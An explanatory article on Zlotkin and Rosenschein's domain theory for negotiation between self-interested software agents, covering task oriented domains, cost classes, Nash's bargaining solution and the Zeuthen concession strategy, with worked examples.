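# Designing negotiation rules for self-interested agents: the domain theory of Zlotkin and Rosenschein

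## What problem does the theory set out to solve?

Domain theory is about negotiation between computer programs that serve different owners. Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein began it at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in the late 1980s and published its fullest versions in 1996. It is part of the study of multiagent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with several programs acting in one environment. Most of its tools come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Typical cases are telephone networks that could carry some of each other's traffic, or calendar programs looking for an hour when their owners can meet. Zlotkin and Rosenschein sorted such cases by how the programs can affect each other. For each type, they tried to work out which negotiation rules lead to good agreements and which reward lying.

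Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, imagine a standards meeting where representatives of several companies decide how their agents will negotiate. (An agent here is a program that pursues its owner's goals.) The representatives compare several sets of rules and the properties proved for each. One set guarantees the best total result but may leave a single agent very badly off. Another keeps the agents' gains close together but leaves everyone slightly worse off. Under a third, no company gains by having its agent report a false traffic load. The representatives choose a set, and each company then programs its own agents in its own interest.

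That last step is the difficult one, because the meeting can settle the rules but has no control over the programs. The companies may also want different things from the rules. In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a lecture from September 1993, Rosenschein and Zlotkin describe a meeting where one designer asks for quick agreements, a second (from IBM) worries about manipulative agents, and a third cares mostly about average utility. The researchers saw their job as telling the designers what each set of rules would do and leaving the choice to them.

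### Choosing the game

Most game theory takes a game as given and works out how rational players would play it. In mechanism design, the designer starts from the result she wants and looks for a game whose self-interested players will produce it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (also 1996), described their work as mechanism design. They wanted to design the interaction itself, whereas others had used game theory to decide how to program a computer for a particular interaction. They claimed no new mathematics, but they thought game theory suits computers better than people. A "strategy" in the textbook sense is a complete plan fixed before play begins, which is a fair description of a program but an odd thing to attribute to a person. They granted that programs, like people, lack the unlimited reasoning power that game theory often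 assumes.

An example from the 1993 lecture shows how much the rules can matter. A telephone collects bids from long-distance carriers each time its owner dials. MCI can carry the call at an acceptable profit for 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23. If the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid, MCI's programmers have a reason to bid above 18. If they guess that no rival will go below 22, they may bid 21 and lose the call to AT&T at 20, even though MCI could carry it for less. Every company also has a reason to spend money on modelling its rivals. Suppose instead that the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. MCI's bid then affects whether it wins but not how much it receives for a call it wins. Bidding above 18 can lose MCI a call worth having, and bidding below 18 changes the outcome only when MCI wins a call that pays less than 18. Each company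 therefore does best to program its telephone agent to bid honestly, whatever the other companies do.

This second rule, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin credit to Vickrey, depends on monetary payments. Domain theory does not use money, so they had to find other ways to give agents a reason to be honest, and they did not always succeed.

None of this trouble arises when one organisation builds all the agents. Distributed problem solving, the older research tradition, assumes a single designer with a single measure of success. If she can show that some behaviour is good for the whole system, she writes it into every agent. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed that virtually everyone in the field assumed agents had identical or non-conflicting goals, and they named this the "benevolent agent assumption". Moses, Shoham and Tennenholtz later proposed "social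 laws" for artificial agents, similar to traffic rules, to spare them the effort of negotiating. Zlotkin and Rosenschein saw the similarity to their own project, but also saw that agents obey a social law because their designer made them obey it, and that a company controlling only its own agent might do better by breaking it. They described the difference between distributed problem solving and their own work as one of research agendas. An outside observer may not be able to tell which kind of system is running, since one designer may build agents that compete, and selfish agents may find it worthwhile to help each other.

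### The vocabulary, with a small example

A *domain* is the environment in which agents meet, including which actions they can take, what those actions cost, and what can count as a goal. An *encounter* is one meeting within it, given by the starting situation and each agent's goal. The *protocol* is the public set of rules for which deals the agents may propose and in what order they make and accept offers. A *strategy* is how one agent negotiates within those rules. In chess, the protocol would be the rules for moving the pieces, and a strategy would be a player's way of choosing moves. A *mechanism* is a protocol together with the strategy recommended for it.

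To compare deals one needs costs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the case of two neighbours who each drive several children to different schools and could share the driving. Give it some invented numbers. Neighbour A, alone in the world, would drive 10 minutes each morning, and neighbour B would drive 6. These are their *stand-alone costs*. The *utility* of a deal to an agent is its stand-alone cost minus what it expects to pay under the deal, so it measures minutes saved. ("Expects", because some deals involve drawing lots.) Suppose the protocol allows three deals:

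| Deal | A drives | B drives | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 8 | 8 | −2 |

A deal is *individually rational* if it gives no agent negative utility. The third deal fails because B would rather drive alone. A deal is *Pareto optimal* if no other deal is better for one agent and no worse for the other. The second deal fails because the first saves A another minute and leaves B no worse off. The *negotiation set* contains the deals that meet both conditions. Here that is only the first deal, so the agents have no conflict over which deal to choose.

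If there is also a fourth deal, in which A drives 8 minutes and B drives 3, it gives them utilities of 2 and 3. The first and fourth deals then both belong to the negotiation set, and the neighbours have to bargain because A prefers the first and B the fourth. Zlotkin and Rosenschein generally favour protocols that lead to the deal with the highest product of utilities, a solution they took from John Nash's theory of bargaining. The product is 3 for the first deal and 6 for the fourth, so the neighbours settle on the fourth.

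Stand-alone cost is a sensible baseline only if each agent could achieve its goal alone. If the two households shared a car, B could not count on a six-minute drive. For such cases, Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead use the *worth* of the goal as the baseline, meaning the highest expected cost an agent will accept to have it achieved. If B's goal were worth 9 minutes to it, the third deal would give B a utility of 1 and become individually rational.

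Two more terms concern the programs that the companies write. A pair of strategies is in *Nash equilibrium* if neither agent can do better by switching while the other keeps to its strategy. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if telling the truth is an equilibrium strategy under it. The neighbours' mechanism is not incentive compatible, at least if each simply reports a stand-alone cost and the other believes it. Suppose A claims that driving alone would take only 8 minutes, and so appears to have less to gain from a deal. A's apparent utility drops to zero for the fourth deal and to 1 for the first. The first deal now has the highest product of utilities, so A saves a minute at B's expense, driving 7 minutes instead of 8.

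The revelation principle is a general result in game theory about such declarations. If a designer can achieve an outcome with an indirect mechanism, she can also achieve it with one that asks the agents for their private information and gives them reason to answer truthfully. This makes the agents' task simple, though the mechanism may be complicated. The principle does not guarantee that some mechanism can produce an efficient result.

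Nash equilibrium is the weakest of the standard equilibrium notions. Perfect equilibrium is stricter, requiring that an agent never have reason to abandon its strategy partway through the game. Dominant strategy equilibrium is stricter still, requiring a strategy that is best whatever the opponent does, as honest bidding was in the second telephone auction. Classical mechanism design also tends to require a unique equilibrium, so that the players cannot end up in a bad one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein require only one Nash equilibrium with an efficient outcome. Their reason is that the companies at the standards meeting publish a recommended strategy along with the protocol, so everybody knows which equilibrium to expect, and no single company gains by departing from it. Where an agent might be tempted to deviate partway through, Zlotkin and Rosenschein add rules, such as a penalty for breaking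 a public commitment. The argument seems sound, but it depends heavily on publication, because a Nash equilibrium gives a company no reason to follow the standard if it suspects that the others won't.

### Five criteria for judging rules

Zlotkin and Rosenschein list five properties that the people at the meeting might care about, and acknowledge that each person may weigh them differently.

The first is efficiency: an agreement should not waste utility. This could mean Pareto optimality or global optimality, the highest possible sum of utilities. The two long papers of 1996 contradict each other on how these are related. In the paper on state oriented domains, global optimality implies Pareto optimality but not the reverse, while in the one on task oriented domains neither implies the other. The paper on state oriented domains is correct. If another deal were better for one agent and no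 worse for the other, its sum would be higher, so a deal with the highest sum must be Pareto optimal. But global optimality does not guarantee individual rationality. The neighbours' third deal has the highest total, 6 minutes saved, and B would refuse it. This is why Zlotkin and Rosenschein give Pareto optimality the main role and treat the sum as secondary. They are slightly inconsistent about this, since elsewhere in both papers they say the mechanism should maximise the sum of utilities.

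Stability means that no designer has an incentive to depart from the agreed strategy. It matters most in open systems, where new agents keep arriving with new goals and perhaps new tactics. Zlotkin and Rosenschein regard efficiency without stability as nearly worthless, because agents that try to outguess each other will sometimes reach a result that is bad for both. In some encounters, however, the designers have to give up either efficiency or stability to get the other.

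Simplicity means that the rules require little computation and communication. It follows in part from stability, because agents don't need to work out an opponent's strategy if the best strategy is public knowledge. Distribution means that the rules need no central decision maker, which could become a bottleneck or stop the whole system if it failed.

The last criterion, symmetry, has two versions. In the state oriented paper, it means that no agent plays a special role. If the protocol needed a coordinator, the agents would first have to negotiate over who that was, and that negotiation might need a coordinator too. The task oriented paper's looser version lets a mechanism treat agents differently for a relevant reason, such as one having many more tasks, but not because of who manufactured them.

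### Six standing assumptions

Zlotkin and Rosenschein state six assumptions that hold throughout the state oriented paper:

1. Expected utility maximization: a designer builds an agent that prefers a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50.
2. Isolated negotiations: nothing that happens in one negotiation affects another, so there are no reputations, favours or threats about next time.
3. Comparable utilities: the designers can convert different agents' utilities into common units.
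4. Symmetric abilities: every agent can perform the same operations, at the same cost.
5. Binding commitments: agents keep their public promises, and someone can monitor this and if necessary enforce it.
6. No explicit transfer of utility: there is no money with which one agent could compensate another for a poor deal.

How far real agents meet these conditions is a separate question from what follows if they do. The sixth condition, which rules out money, shapes the theory most. Without money, an agent can compensate another only by taking on more of the work or by accepting worse odds in a lottery over who does it. Rosenschein had also worked with Eithan Ephrati on a method that does use payments, a voting procedure called the Clarke tax. It works for any number of agents and makes honesty a dominant strategy, but the group loses whatever its members pay because the taxes have to leave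 the system. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory avoids that loss, but it has a weaker equilibrium and is mostly limited to two agents.

### From 1985 to 1996

The line of work starts with Rosenschein's doctoral research at Stanford. Rosenschein and Genesereth modelled an encounter as a payoff matrix and added promises to it. Each agent announces a move and an "offer group", the set of joint outcomes it would accept. If the offer groups overlap, a fair arbiter picks an outcome from the overlap and the agents must carry it out. Otherwise, each agent makes its announced move. All the agents make a single offer at the same time, so they don't bargain in the ordinary sense. The research focused on how different assumptions about the other agents' rationality changed which offers made sense.

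In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) kept the standard definition of rationality and studied the negotiation itself, which they now modelled as a sequence of offers and concessions. Their example was two postmen who can exchange letters before setting out on their rounds. They first assumed that each agent knows everything relevant, then dropped that assumption and asked whether a postman could gain by hiding a letter or inventing one. Their remark that designers who choose their agents' strategies are playing a "meta-game" is an early form of the standards meeting.

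The postmen can always do at least as well working together as working alone. *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains*, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein presented in 1990, covers encounters in which the negotiation set may be empty, and redefines utility so that more of them have a cooperative solution. A journal version, *Cooperation and conflict resolution via negotiation* (1991), arranges the kinds of deal in a hierarchy, including one in which the agents negotiate over two joint plans at once.

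By then they had a collection of results tied to two examples, the postmen and a world of blocks in numbered slots. As Zlotkin and Rosenschein later admitted, it was unclear which results would carry over to a new case, such as two agents querying the same database. They developed the domain theory to address this problem. *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1993) set out its first part, and *Rules of Encounter* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994) brought the material together as a book. Three journal papers followed in 1996, one in July on goals that agents can partly meet and the two long ones in October.

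Rosenschein claims on his Hebrew University page that the 1985 paper was the first AI research to analyse interactions between agents with game theory, and that the papers from 1989 on were the first to bring mechanism design into the field.

### Three kinds of domain

In a *task oriented domain*, each agent has a list of tasks that it can always do alone, so other agents can only help. In a *state oriented domain*, a goal is a set of acceptable states of the world, and an agent's actions can have side effects that help or obstruct other agents. In a *worth oriented domain*, each agent assigns a value to every state, so a goal can be partly met.

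Each kind of domain contains the one before it. A list of tasks can be described as a state oriented goal, namely the set of states in which the tasks are done. A state oriented goal can in turn be described as a worth function with only two values, one for the acceptable states and zero for the rest. So if a mechanism is efficient or stable in every state oriented domain, it is so in every task oriented one. The reverse does not follow, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein warn that a mechanism may lose its efficiency or its stability when it is applied to a more general kind of domain. Counterexamples from a narrower kind still apply to the broader one, since an encounter between two postmen in which one gains by lying is also an encounter in a state oriented domain.

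## What deals are possible when agents can only help each other?

Agents in a task oriented domain can always do their own tasks without a deal, just as neighbours can each drive their own children to school. Whether they can do better depends on which kinds of deal the protocol allows and on how the cost of a set of tasks grows as tasks are added.

### The formal definition

Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a task oriented domain as a triple (T, A, c). T is the set of all possible tasks, each of them indivisible, and A is the list of agents. For every finite set of tasks X, the cost function c gives the cost c(X) to a single agent of carrying out all the tasks in X. This function must be monotonic, meaning that adding tasks never lowers the cost, so c(X) ≤ c(Y) whenever Y contains X. Doing nothing must have zero cost, so c(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty set.

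An encounter between two agents is a pair of finite task sets (T₁, T₂), where agent 1 must complete the tasks in T₁ and agent 2 must complete those in T₂.

The cost of a set of tasks depends only on the tasks, not on which agent does them or what the other agents are doing. All the agents are therefore equally capable, and none interferes with another. Agent 1's stand-alone cost is c(T₁).

The main example is the postmen domain. Agents start at a post office with letters for addresses on a map, visit those addresses and return. A task is an address to visit, and the cost c(X) is just the length of the shortest round trip through all the addresses in X. Agents can carry any number of letters and swap them before setting out without adding to this cost, so a postman who is already passing a house can take a colleague's letter there without travelling farther.

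The delivery domain is nearly the same. Agents take containers from a distribution point to warehouses, but they don't have to come back, so c(X) is the length of the shortest one-way route. In the fax domain, an agent pays a charge to connect to each number and can then send as many faxes there as it likes. The cost of a list is the sum of its connection charges.

In the database domain, each agent has a set X of queries to run on a common database, and c(X) is the smallest number of database operations that produces all the records. Suppose one agent wants the women employees who earn over $50,000 and another wants the women employees with more than ten years of seniority. Extracting the women employees once serves both agents, since they can share results at no cost. In the last example, the black/white hole domain, agents put pegs in holes and take them out. One agent cares only about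 the black holes and the other only about the white ones, and the cost is the number of times an agent picks up a peg or puts one down.

### Pure deals and lotteries

A *pure deal* is a pair of task sets (D₁, D₂) that together contain exactly the tasks on the two original lists, so D₁ ∪ D₂ = T₁ ∪ T₂. Agent 1 does the tasks in D₁ at cost c(D₁), and agent 2 does those in D₂ at cost c(D₂).

When Zlotkin and Rosenschein first studied the postmen in 1989, they required the two parts of a deal to have nothing in common. This made sense because they were dividing a pile of letters, and no letter was in both agents' bags. In the 1996 version the tasks are addresses, and both agents may have mail for the same address, so the two parts of a deal may overlap. Otherwise the *conflict deal* (T₁, T₂), in which the agents fail to agree and each does its own original tasks, would not always count as a deal.

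In this notation, the utility of a deal δ to agent k is:

Utilityₖ(δ) = c(Tₖ) − Costₖ(δ)

The conflict deal gives both agents a utility of zero, and neither will accept less.

A *mixed deal* adds a lottery. The agents agree on a division (D₁, D₂) and a probability p. With probability p agent 1 does D₁ and agent 2 does D₂, and with probability 1 − p they swap. The expected costs are:

Cost₁ = p·c(D₁) + (1 − p)·c(D₂)

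Cost₂ = (1 − p)·c(D₁) + p·c(D₂)

An *all-or-nothing deal* is the mixed deal in which one part contains every task and the other is empty. Agent 1 does everything with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p.

Lotteries matter because tasks are indivisible. Two postmen can divide a list of addresses in only finitely many ways, and possibly none of these benefits both. The probability in a lottery can take any value between 0 and 1, so the agents can adjust the terms as finely as they like.

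### One encounter in numbers

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give a postmen encounter whose printed costs fit this map. Seven places, a to g, lie in alphabetical order on a ring road, and an eighth, h, lies on a shortcut between a and d. Neighbouring places are 1 unit apart, and the post office is at a. Agent 1 has letters for d, e, f and g, and agent 2 has letters for b and c.

| Addresses to visit | A shortest round trip | Length |
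|---|---|---|
| d, e, f, g (agent 1's list) | a–h–d–e–f–g–a | 6 |
| b, c (agent 2's list) | a–b–c–b–a | 4 |
| b, c, d, e, f, g (both lists) | a–b–c–d–e–f–g–a | 7 |
| agent 1's list and h | a–h–d–e–f–g–a | 6 |
| both lists and h | a–b–c–d–e–f–g–a–h–a | 9 |

Working separately, the postmen walk 10 units in total. One postman with all the letters would walk 7, so cooperation could save 3 units, even though the two lists have no address in common.

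No pure deal achieves any of this saving. Address e is 3 units from the post office, so whoever goes there walks at least 6. Agent 2 can deliver its own letters by walking only 4, so it will refuse to go to e, and agent 1 must go instead. Agent 1 will not walk more than 6, and every trip of that length that includes e stays on the loop through h, d, e, f and g. Agent 2 must therefore visit b and c, which is the conflict deal again.

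An all-or-nothing deal does better. Suppose agent 1 walks the whole ring with probability p, and otherwise agent 2 walks it. Agent 1 then expects to walk 7p units, for a utility of 6 − 7p, and agent 2 expects to walk 7(1 − p), for a utility of 7p − 3. Both utilities are nonnegative when p is between 3/7 and 6/7, and they always add up to 3. At p = 9/14, agent 1 expects to walk 4.5 units and agent 2 expects to walk 2.5. Each saves 1.5, which is the equal division that Zlotkin and Rosenschein's mechanisms select.

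For the lottery to work, the agents must care only about the expected distance they walk, because the loser walks 7 units, more than either postman would have walked alone.

### When pooling the tasks never costs more

The all-or-nothing deal worked because one long round was shorter than two separate ones. A domain is *subadditive* if combining two sets of tasks never costs more than doing them separately:

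c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y)

The postmen domain is subadditive on every map. A postman can visit all the addresses in X and Y by making the shortest round trip for X and then the shortest round trip for Y, so the shortest combined trip cannot be longer than those two trips together.

This argument assumes that the first trip ends where the second begins, which isn't true in the delivery domain. If one warehouse is 1 unit to the left of the distribution point and another is 1 unit to the right, delivering to either one alone takes 1 unit of travel. Delivering to both takes 3, because the agent has to walk back through the distribution point. Two agents with one delivery each would therefore walk 2 units in total if they worked separately, and 3 if a lottery assigned both deliveries to one of them. Neither agent can harm the other, since each can refuse to cooperate, but pooling their work would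 be a mistake.

In a subadditive domain, by contrast, the agents can replace any mixed deal with an all-or-nothing deal that is at least as good for both. Take a mixed deal that divides the tasks into D₁ and D₂. Put all the tasks together and choose a new probability q so that agent 1's expected cost stays exactly as it was:

q = [p·c(D₁) + (1 − p)·c(D₂)] / c(D₁ ∪ D₂)

This is a valid probability, because neither part can cost more than the whole. Agent 2 bears the rest of the total expected cost. Because of subadditivity, pooling cannot raise this total, so agent 2 bears no more than before. If pooling strictly lowers the total, the original deal was not Pareto optimal.

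Zlotkin and Rosenschein found this result somewhat surprising in 1989, and they pointed out that it does not account for time. Two postmen working in parallel may finish sooner than one who does everything. They argued that the set of acceptable deals stays the same if each postman can go home when his own part is done. But if both must wait at the post office until the last letter is delivered, the set can change completely, and an agent may object even to a deal in which the other does all the work. In the encounter above, the all-or-nothing deal would keep both postmen busy or waiting for 7 units of time, whereas alone they would need 6 and 4.

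### Concave and modular costs

Subadditivity compares doing two lists together with doing them apart. A stricter condition concerns what happens when an agent that already has some work takes on more. A domain is *concave* if extra tasks never add more to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. In symbols, whenever Y contains X, any set of tasks Z satisfies:

c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X)

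Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe concave domains as more predictable. An agent that knows how much work a set of tasks Z would add to its present list also knows that Z will add no more than that if the list grows in the meantime.

This property is now usually called *submodularity*, though Okamoto, in *Traveling salesman games with the Monge property*, treats "concave" as a synonym. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) explains it as diminishing returns, with the example that a new friend adds less to your life the more friends you already have. In a task oriented domain, the extra cost of adding a task diminishes as the agent has more tasks.

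The standard definition of submodularity, given in Bach's *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011), requires that c(X) + c(Y) ≥ c(X ∪ Y) + c(X ∩ Y) for any two sets, where X ∩ Y is what they have in common. Bach proves that this is equivalent to diminishing returns for one new item at a time. Zlotkin and Rosenschein allow Z to contain several tasks, some of which may already be in Y. This makes no difference when costs are monotonic, because adding a task already in Y leaves Y unchanged and cannot lower the cost of X.

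In a *modular* domain, Bach's inequality becomes an equality:

c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y)

If X and Y have nothing in common, the last term is c(∅), which is zero, so the cost of doing both is the sum of their costs. Any set can be split repeatedly in this way until only single tasks remain. A modular cost function with c(∅) = 0 therefore gives each task a fixed cost, and the cost of a set is the sum of the costs of its tasks, as Bach also proves. The fax domain works this way. Two agents there can save only if they both need to reach the same number, whereas the postmen above saved 3 units with no address in common.

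The three classes are nested. Every modular domain is concave, since an equality satisfies the corresponding inequality. Every concave domain is subadditive, because c(X ∩ Y) is never negative and dropping it from Bach's inequality leaves c(X) + c(Y) ≥ c(X ∪ Y). Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove the second step by letting X be the empty set in their own definition of concavity, which implies that the cost of adding Z to Y is at most the cost of Z alone.

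### Where the examples belong

The narrowest class that a domain belongs to affects which lies an agent can profit from. Two of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's published classifications are wrong.

| Domain | Narrowest class, as printed | Narrowest class, on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fax | modular | modular |
| Postmen, star-shaped map with the post office at the centre | modular | modular |
| Postmen, equal roads between all pairs of places | modular | concave |
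| Postmen, map without loops | concave | concave |
| Database queries | concave | subadditive |
| Postmen, any map | subadditive | subadditive |
| Black/white holes | subadditive | subadditive |
| Delivery | none of the three | none of the three |

The ring road with a shortcut shows why the postmen domain is not concave in general. Suppose a postman with letters for d, e, f and g receives one more, for h. The shortest trip already passes through h, so the cost stays at 6. If the postman also has letters for b and c, the shortest trip is the ring, which misses h, and the extra letter requires a detour that raises the cost from 7 to 9.

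Something similar happens with the pegs. Suppose hole 1 is empty and holes 2 and 3 are full. Filling hole 1 takes two operations, and an agent that also has to empty hole 3 can use the peg from there without any extra operations. But if the agent already has to fill hole 1 and empty hole 2, it moves the peg from 2 to 1, and emptying hole 3 then takes two more operations.

On a map without loops (a tree), the postman has no such choice of routes, because there is only one way to reach each address without doubling back. The shortest round trip uses each road it needs exactly twice, once out and once back. The roads needed for a list of addresses form a connected network that includes the post office, and a new address adds twice its distance from the nearest point of this network. If more addresses are added to a list, the new network contains the old one, so the new address is no further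 from it and adds no more distance. This proves concavity for one extra address, and adding the addresses in Z one at a time proves it for any Z.

Trees are not the only maps that give concave costs whatever the lengths of the roads. Herer and Penn worked out exactly which maps do, and Platz (2019) restates their condition in *On the Submodularity of Multi-depot Traveling Salesman Games*. For any two places, some sets of other places would, if closed, cut every route between the two except a direct road, with no place closed unnecessarily. A map meets the condition if no such set, for any pair of places, has more than two members. A tree meets it, and so does a simple ring, where closing one place on each side is enough. The ring with a shortcut fails because there are three separate routes between a and d. The abstract of Herer and Penn's *Characterizations of naturally submodular graphs*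 also reports a method for identifying maps that meet the condition in a number of steps proportional to their size.

Costs can still be concave on a map that fails this test if the roads have particular lengths. For instance, Okamoto proves that costs are concave when the post office and all the addresses are corners of a convex polygon and the postmen walk in straight lines. The shortest trip through any selection of addresses then visits them in their order around the polygon, so adding an address never changes the order of the others.

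Modularity is a much stricter condition, and even a tree-shaped map can violate it. If two addresses lie 1 and 2 units from the post office along the same road, separate round trips are 2 and 4 units long. A single 4-unit trip covers both, whereas modularity would require 6. A star-shaped map with the post office at the centre avoids this because each address has its own road.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also give a proof that the postmen domain is modular if roads of equal length join every pair of places. Let each road have length 1. They state that the shortest round trip to a set X of |X| addresses has length |X| + 1, and derive the modularity equation from this formula. But the formula gives 1 for the empty set, and a postman with no letters travels a distance of 0. The equation therefore fails for any two non-empty sets with no address in common. For example, the round trip to a single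 address has length 2 and the trip to two addresses has length 3, but modularity would require 4. The domain is still concave, since the first address adds 2 to the trip and each later one adds 1.

The claim that database queries are concave comes without a proof, and three queries are enough to refute it. Suppose the database already stores three lists: women, employees who earn over $50,000, and employees with more than ten years of seniority. An agent that needs the employees on all three lists can find them in two operations, by intersecting two lists and then intersecting the result with the third. If it also needs the women who earn over $50,000, it can intersect those two lists first, which answers the second query with no extra operations.

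Suppose the agent already needs the high earners with long seniority as well as the employees on all three lists. It can still get both results in two operations by starting with earnings and seniority. Adding the women who earn over $50,000 takes a third operation, because the agent needs three different results and each operation produces only one. The same query therefore adds no operations to the shorter list of queries and one to the longer list, just as the letter for h did. Database queries remain subadditive, but guarantees that hold only for concave domains do not apply to them.

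## How do two agents settle on one deal?

Within the negotiation set, any change that makes one agent better off makes the other worse off. In the ring road lottery, for example, agent 1 wants a low probability of having to walk the whole ring, and agent 2 wants that probability to be high. The designers therefore need a target deal that both agents could accept as reasonable, and a protocol under which selfish agents will reach it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein took the target from John Nash and their first protocol from an older bargaining model by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen.

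### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (in 1950) described a bargaining problem by the pairs of utilities that two parties could reach by agreement and the pair they would get if they failed to agree. He asked which pair they would settle on. Zlotkin and Rosenschein list five conditions that he placed on a fair answer:

1. Individual rationality, measured against the no-agreement point.
2. Pareto optimality.
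3. Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal utility.
4. Invariance: the answer does not depend on the units or the zero point that either party uses. Someone who counts in cents, or who includes $10 already in the bank, gets the same share of $100 as someone who doesn't.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: taking away deals that the parties did not choose does not change their choice. If they would split 10,000 cents evenly, they also split $100 evenly when they can use only whole dollars.

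The only rule that satisfies all five conditions is to choose the pair of utilities with the highest product of gains over the no-agreement point. In domain theory, the conflict deal gives both agents zero utility, so the rule maximizes the product of their utilities.

Nash's proof needs the set of utility pairs to be convex, meaning that if two pairs are available, so is every pair on the straight line between them. Condition 4 allows a choice of units in which the pair with the highest product is (1, 1). No available pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, every pair on the line from it to (1, 1) would be available, and those close enough to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set can then be enlarged until it is symmetric, still without any pair that adds up to more than 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, (1, 1) is the solution for this larger set, and by condition 5 it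 remains the solution when the added pairs are removed.

The rule can also be understood in terms of proportional changes. If switching from the deal with the highest product of utilities to another deal raises one agent's utility by half, it must lower the other's by at least a third.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume the first four conditions, explicitly or implicitly, with a more restrictive version of the fourth. They do not assume the fifth, though they remark that it holds in some cases. It holds in nearly all cases, because a deal with the highest product still has the highest product after other deals are removed. The exception is when two deals tie for the highest product and chance decides between them, since removing one makes the other certain.

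Ties cannot happen in Nash's setting, at least when both agents can gain, because he assumes that the set of possible outcomes is convex. If (4, 2) and (2, 4) are available, (3, 3) is too, and its product is 9 instead of 8. Zlotkin and Rosenschein do not assume that the space of deals is convex or even continuous, because there are only finitely many pure deals and there may be none between (4, 2) and (2, 4).

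So Nash's theorem does not by itself justify the product rule for pure deals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein adopt the rule only as "a reasonable bargaining outcome". They also use it differently from Nash, who wanted to predict what bargainers would agree on. In domain theory, the designers choose the product rule at the standards meeting and then look for a protocol that leads agents to the deal it selects. The agents do not have to care about the product of their utilities while they negotiate.

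### Offers and concessions

The *monotonic concession protocol* dates from the 1989 work on the postmen. Zlotkin and Rosenschein gave it these rules:

1. Both agents simultaneously offer a deal from the negotiation set.
2. In each later round, each agent either repeats its last offer or concedes by offering a deal that is worse for itself. It can never demand more than it did before.
3. If one agent's offer gives the other at least as much as the other is demanding, they agree on that offer. If both offers do this, the one with the higher product of utilities wins, and a coin toss decides between equal products.
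4. If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation ends in the conflict deal.

(The summary in the 1996 paper on task oriented domains skips the comparison of products in rule 3 and goes straight to the coin toss.)

When there are finitely many deals, the negotiation must end, because every round either brings a concession or stops the talks. The rules don't guarantee this for mixed deals (lotteries), because the agents could keep making smaller and smaller concessions without ever reaching agreement. A designer who allowed mixed deals would have to set a minimum concession. Each agent must also know the other's tasks to tell which deals belong to the negotiation set.

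They leave open which agent should concede. Zeuthen had each party decide this for itself by weighing what it could gain by standing firm against the risk of conflict. Suppose agent 1 would get a utility of 6 from its own offer and 1 from agent 2's offer. If agent 1 stands firm, it gets 6 when agent 2 concedes and 0 when agent 2 also stands firm. Let q be agent 1's estimate of the probability that agent 2 will stand firm. Agent 1's expected utility from standing firm is then 6(1 − q), which is at least the 1 it would get by accepting agent 2's offer as long as q is no more than 5/6.

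This highest tolerable probability of conflict is the agent's *risk*:

Risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / utility of own offer

The numerator is what the agent loses by accepting the other agent's offer, and the denominator is what it loses if the negotiation ends in conflict. If an agent's own offer gives it zero utility, Zlotkin and Rosenschein set its risk to 1, since conflict would leave it no worse off.

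In the *Zeuthen strategy*, an agent first proposes the deal in the negotiation set that is best for itself. It concedes whenever its risk is less than or equal to the other agent's, so both agents concede if their risks are equal. Each concession is the smallest that will make the other agent concede next.

Take three deals whose utilities to the two agents are (6, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 5). The negotiation runs as follows:

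| Round | Agent 1 offers | Agent 2 offers | Agent 1's risk | Agent 2's risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 1) | (1, 5) | 5/6 | 4/5 | Agent 2 concedes |
| 2 | (6, 1) | (4, 4) | 1/3 | 3/4 | Agent 1 concedes |
| 3 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | – | – | Agreement |

The agents end up with the deal that has the highest product, 16, although neither was looking for it. Neither agent would have gained by refusing to concede. If agent 2 had repeated its first offer in round 2, agent 1, which had the larger risk, would have repeated its own offer too, and both would have got nothing.

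John Harsanyi proved that two bargainers who follow Zeuthen's criterion always reach Nash's solution. The link is a line of algebra. Call the agents' current offers δ₁ and δ₂, and write u₁ and u₂ for the agents' utilities. Agent 1's risk is 1 − u₁(δ₂)/u₁(δ₁), and agent 2's is 1 − u₂(δ₁)/u₂(δ₂). Agent 1 therefore has the smaller risk exactly when

u₁(δ₂) · u₂(δ₂) > u₁(δ₁) · u₂(δ₁)

So the agent with the smaller risk is always the one whose offer has the lower product. To make the other agent concede next, it must make an offer whose product is at least as high as the other's. The deal with the highest product lies between the two opening offers and always meets this requirement. An agent making the smallest sufficient concession therefore never goes past that deal, and the offers approach it from both sides.

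The agreement need not have the highest sum of utilities. If the first deal were worth (10, 1) instead of (6, 1), its sum would be 11 and its product 10. The agents would still settle on (4, 4), which has a lower sum, 8, but a higher product, 16. With money, agent 1 could pay agent 2 to accept (10, 1) and both would be better off, but domain theory excludes such payments.

In *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006), Endriss says that Rosenschein and Zlotkin's 1994 book *Rules of Encounter* coined the names "monotonic concession protocol" and "Zeuthen strategy", and that the basic ideas date from the 1950s. But the name "Zeuthen strategy" had already appeared in the 1989 paper, and Zeuthen's own work dates from 1930.

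### What goes wrong when the risks are equal

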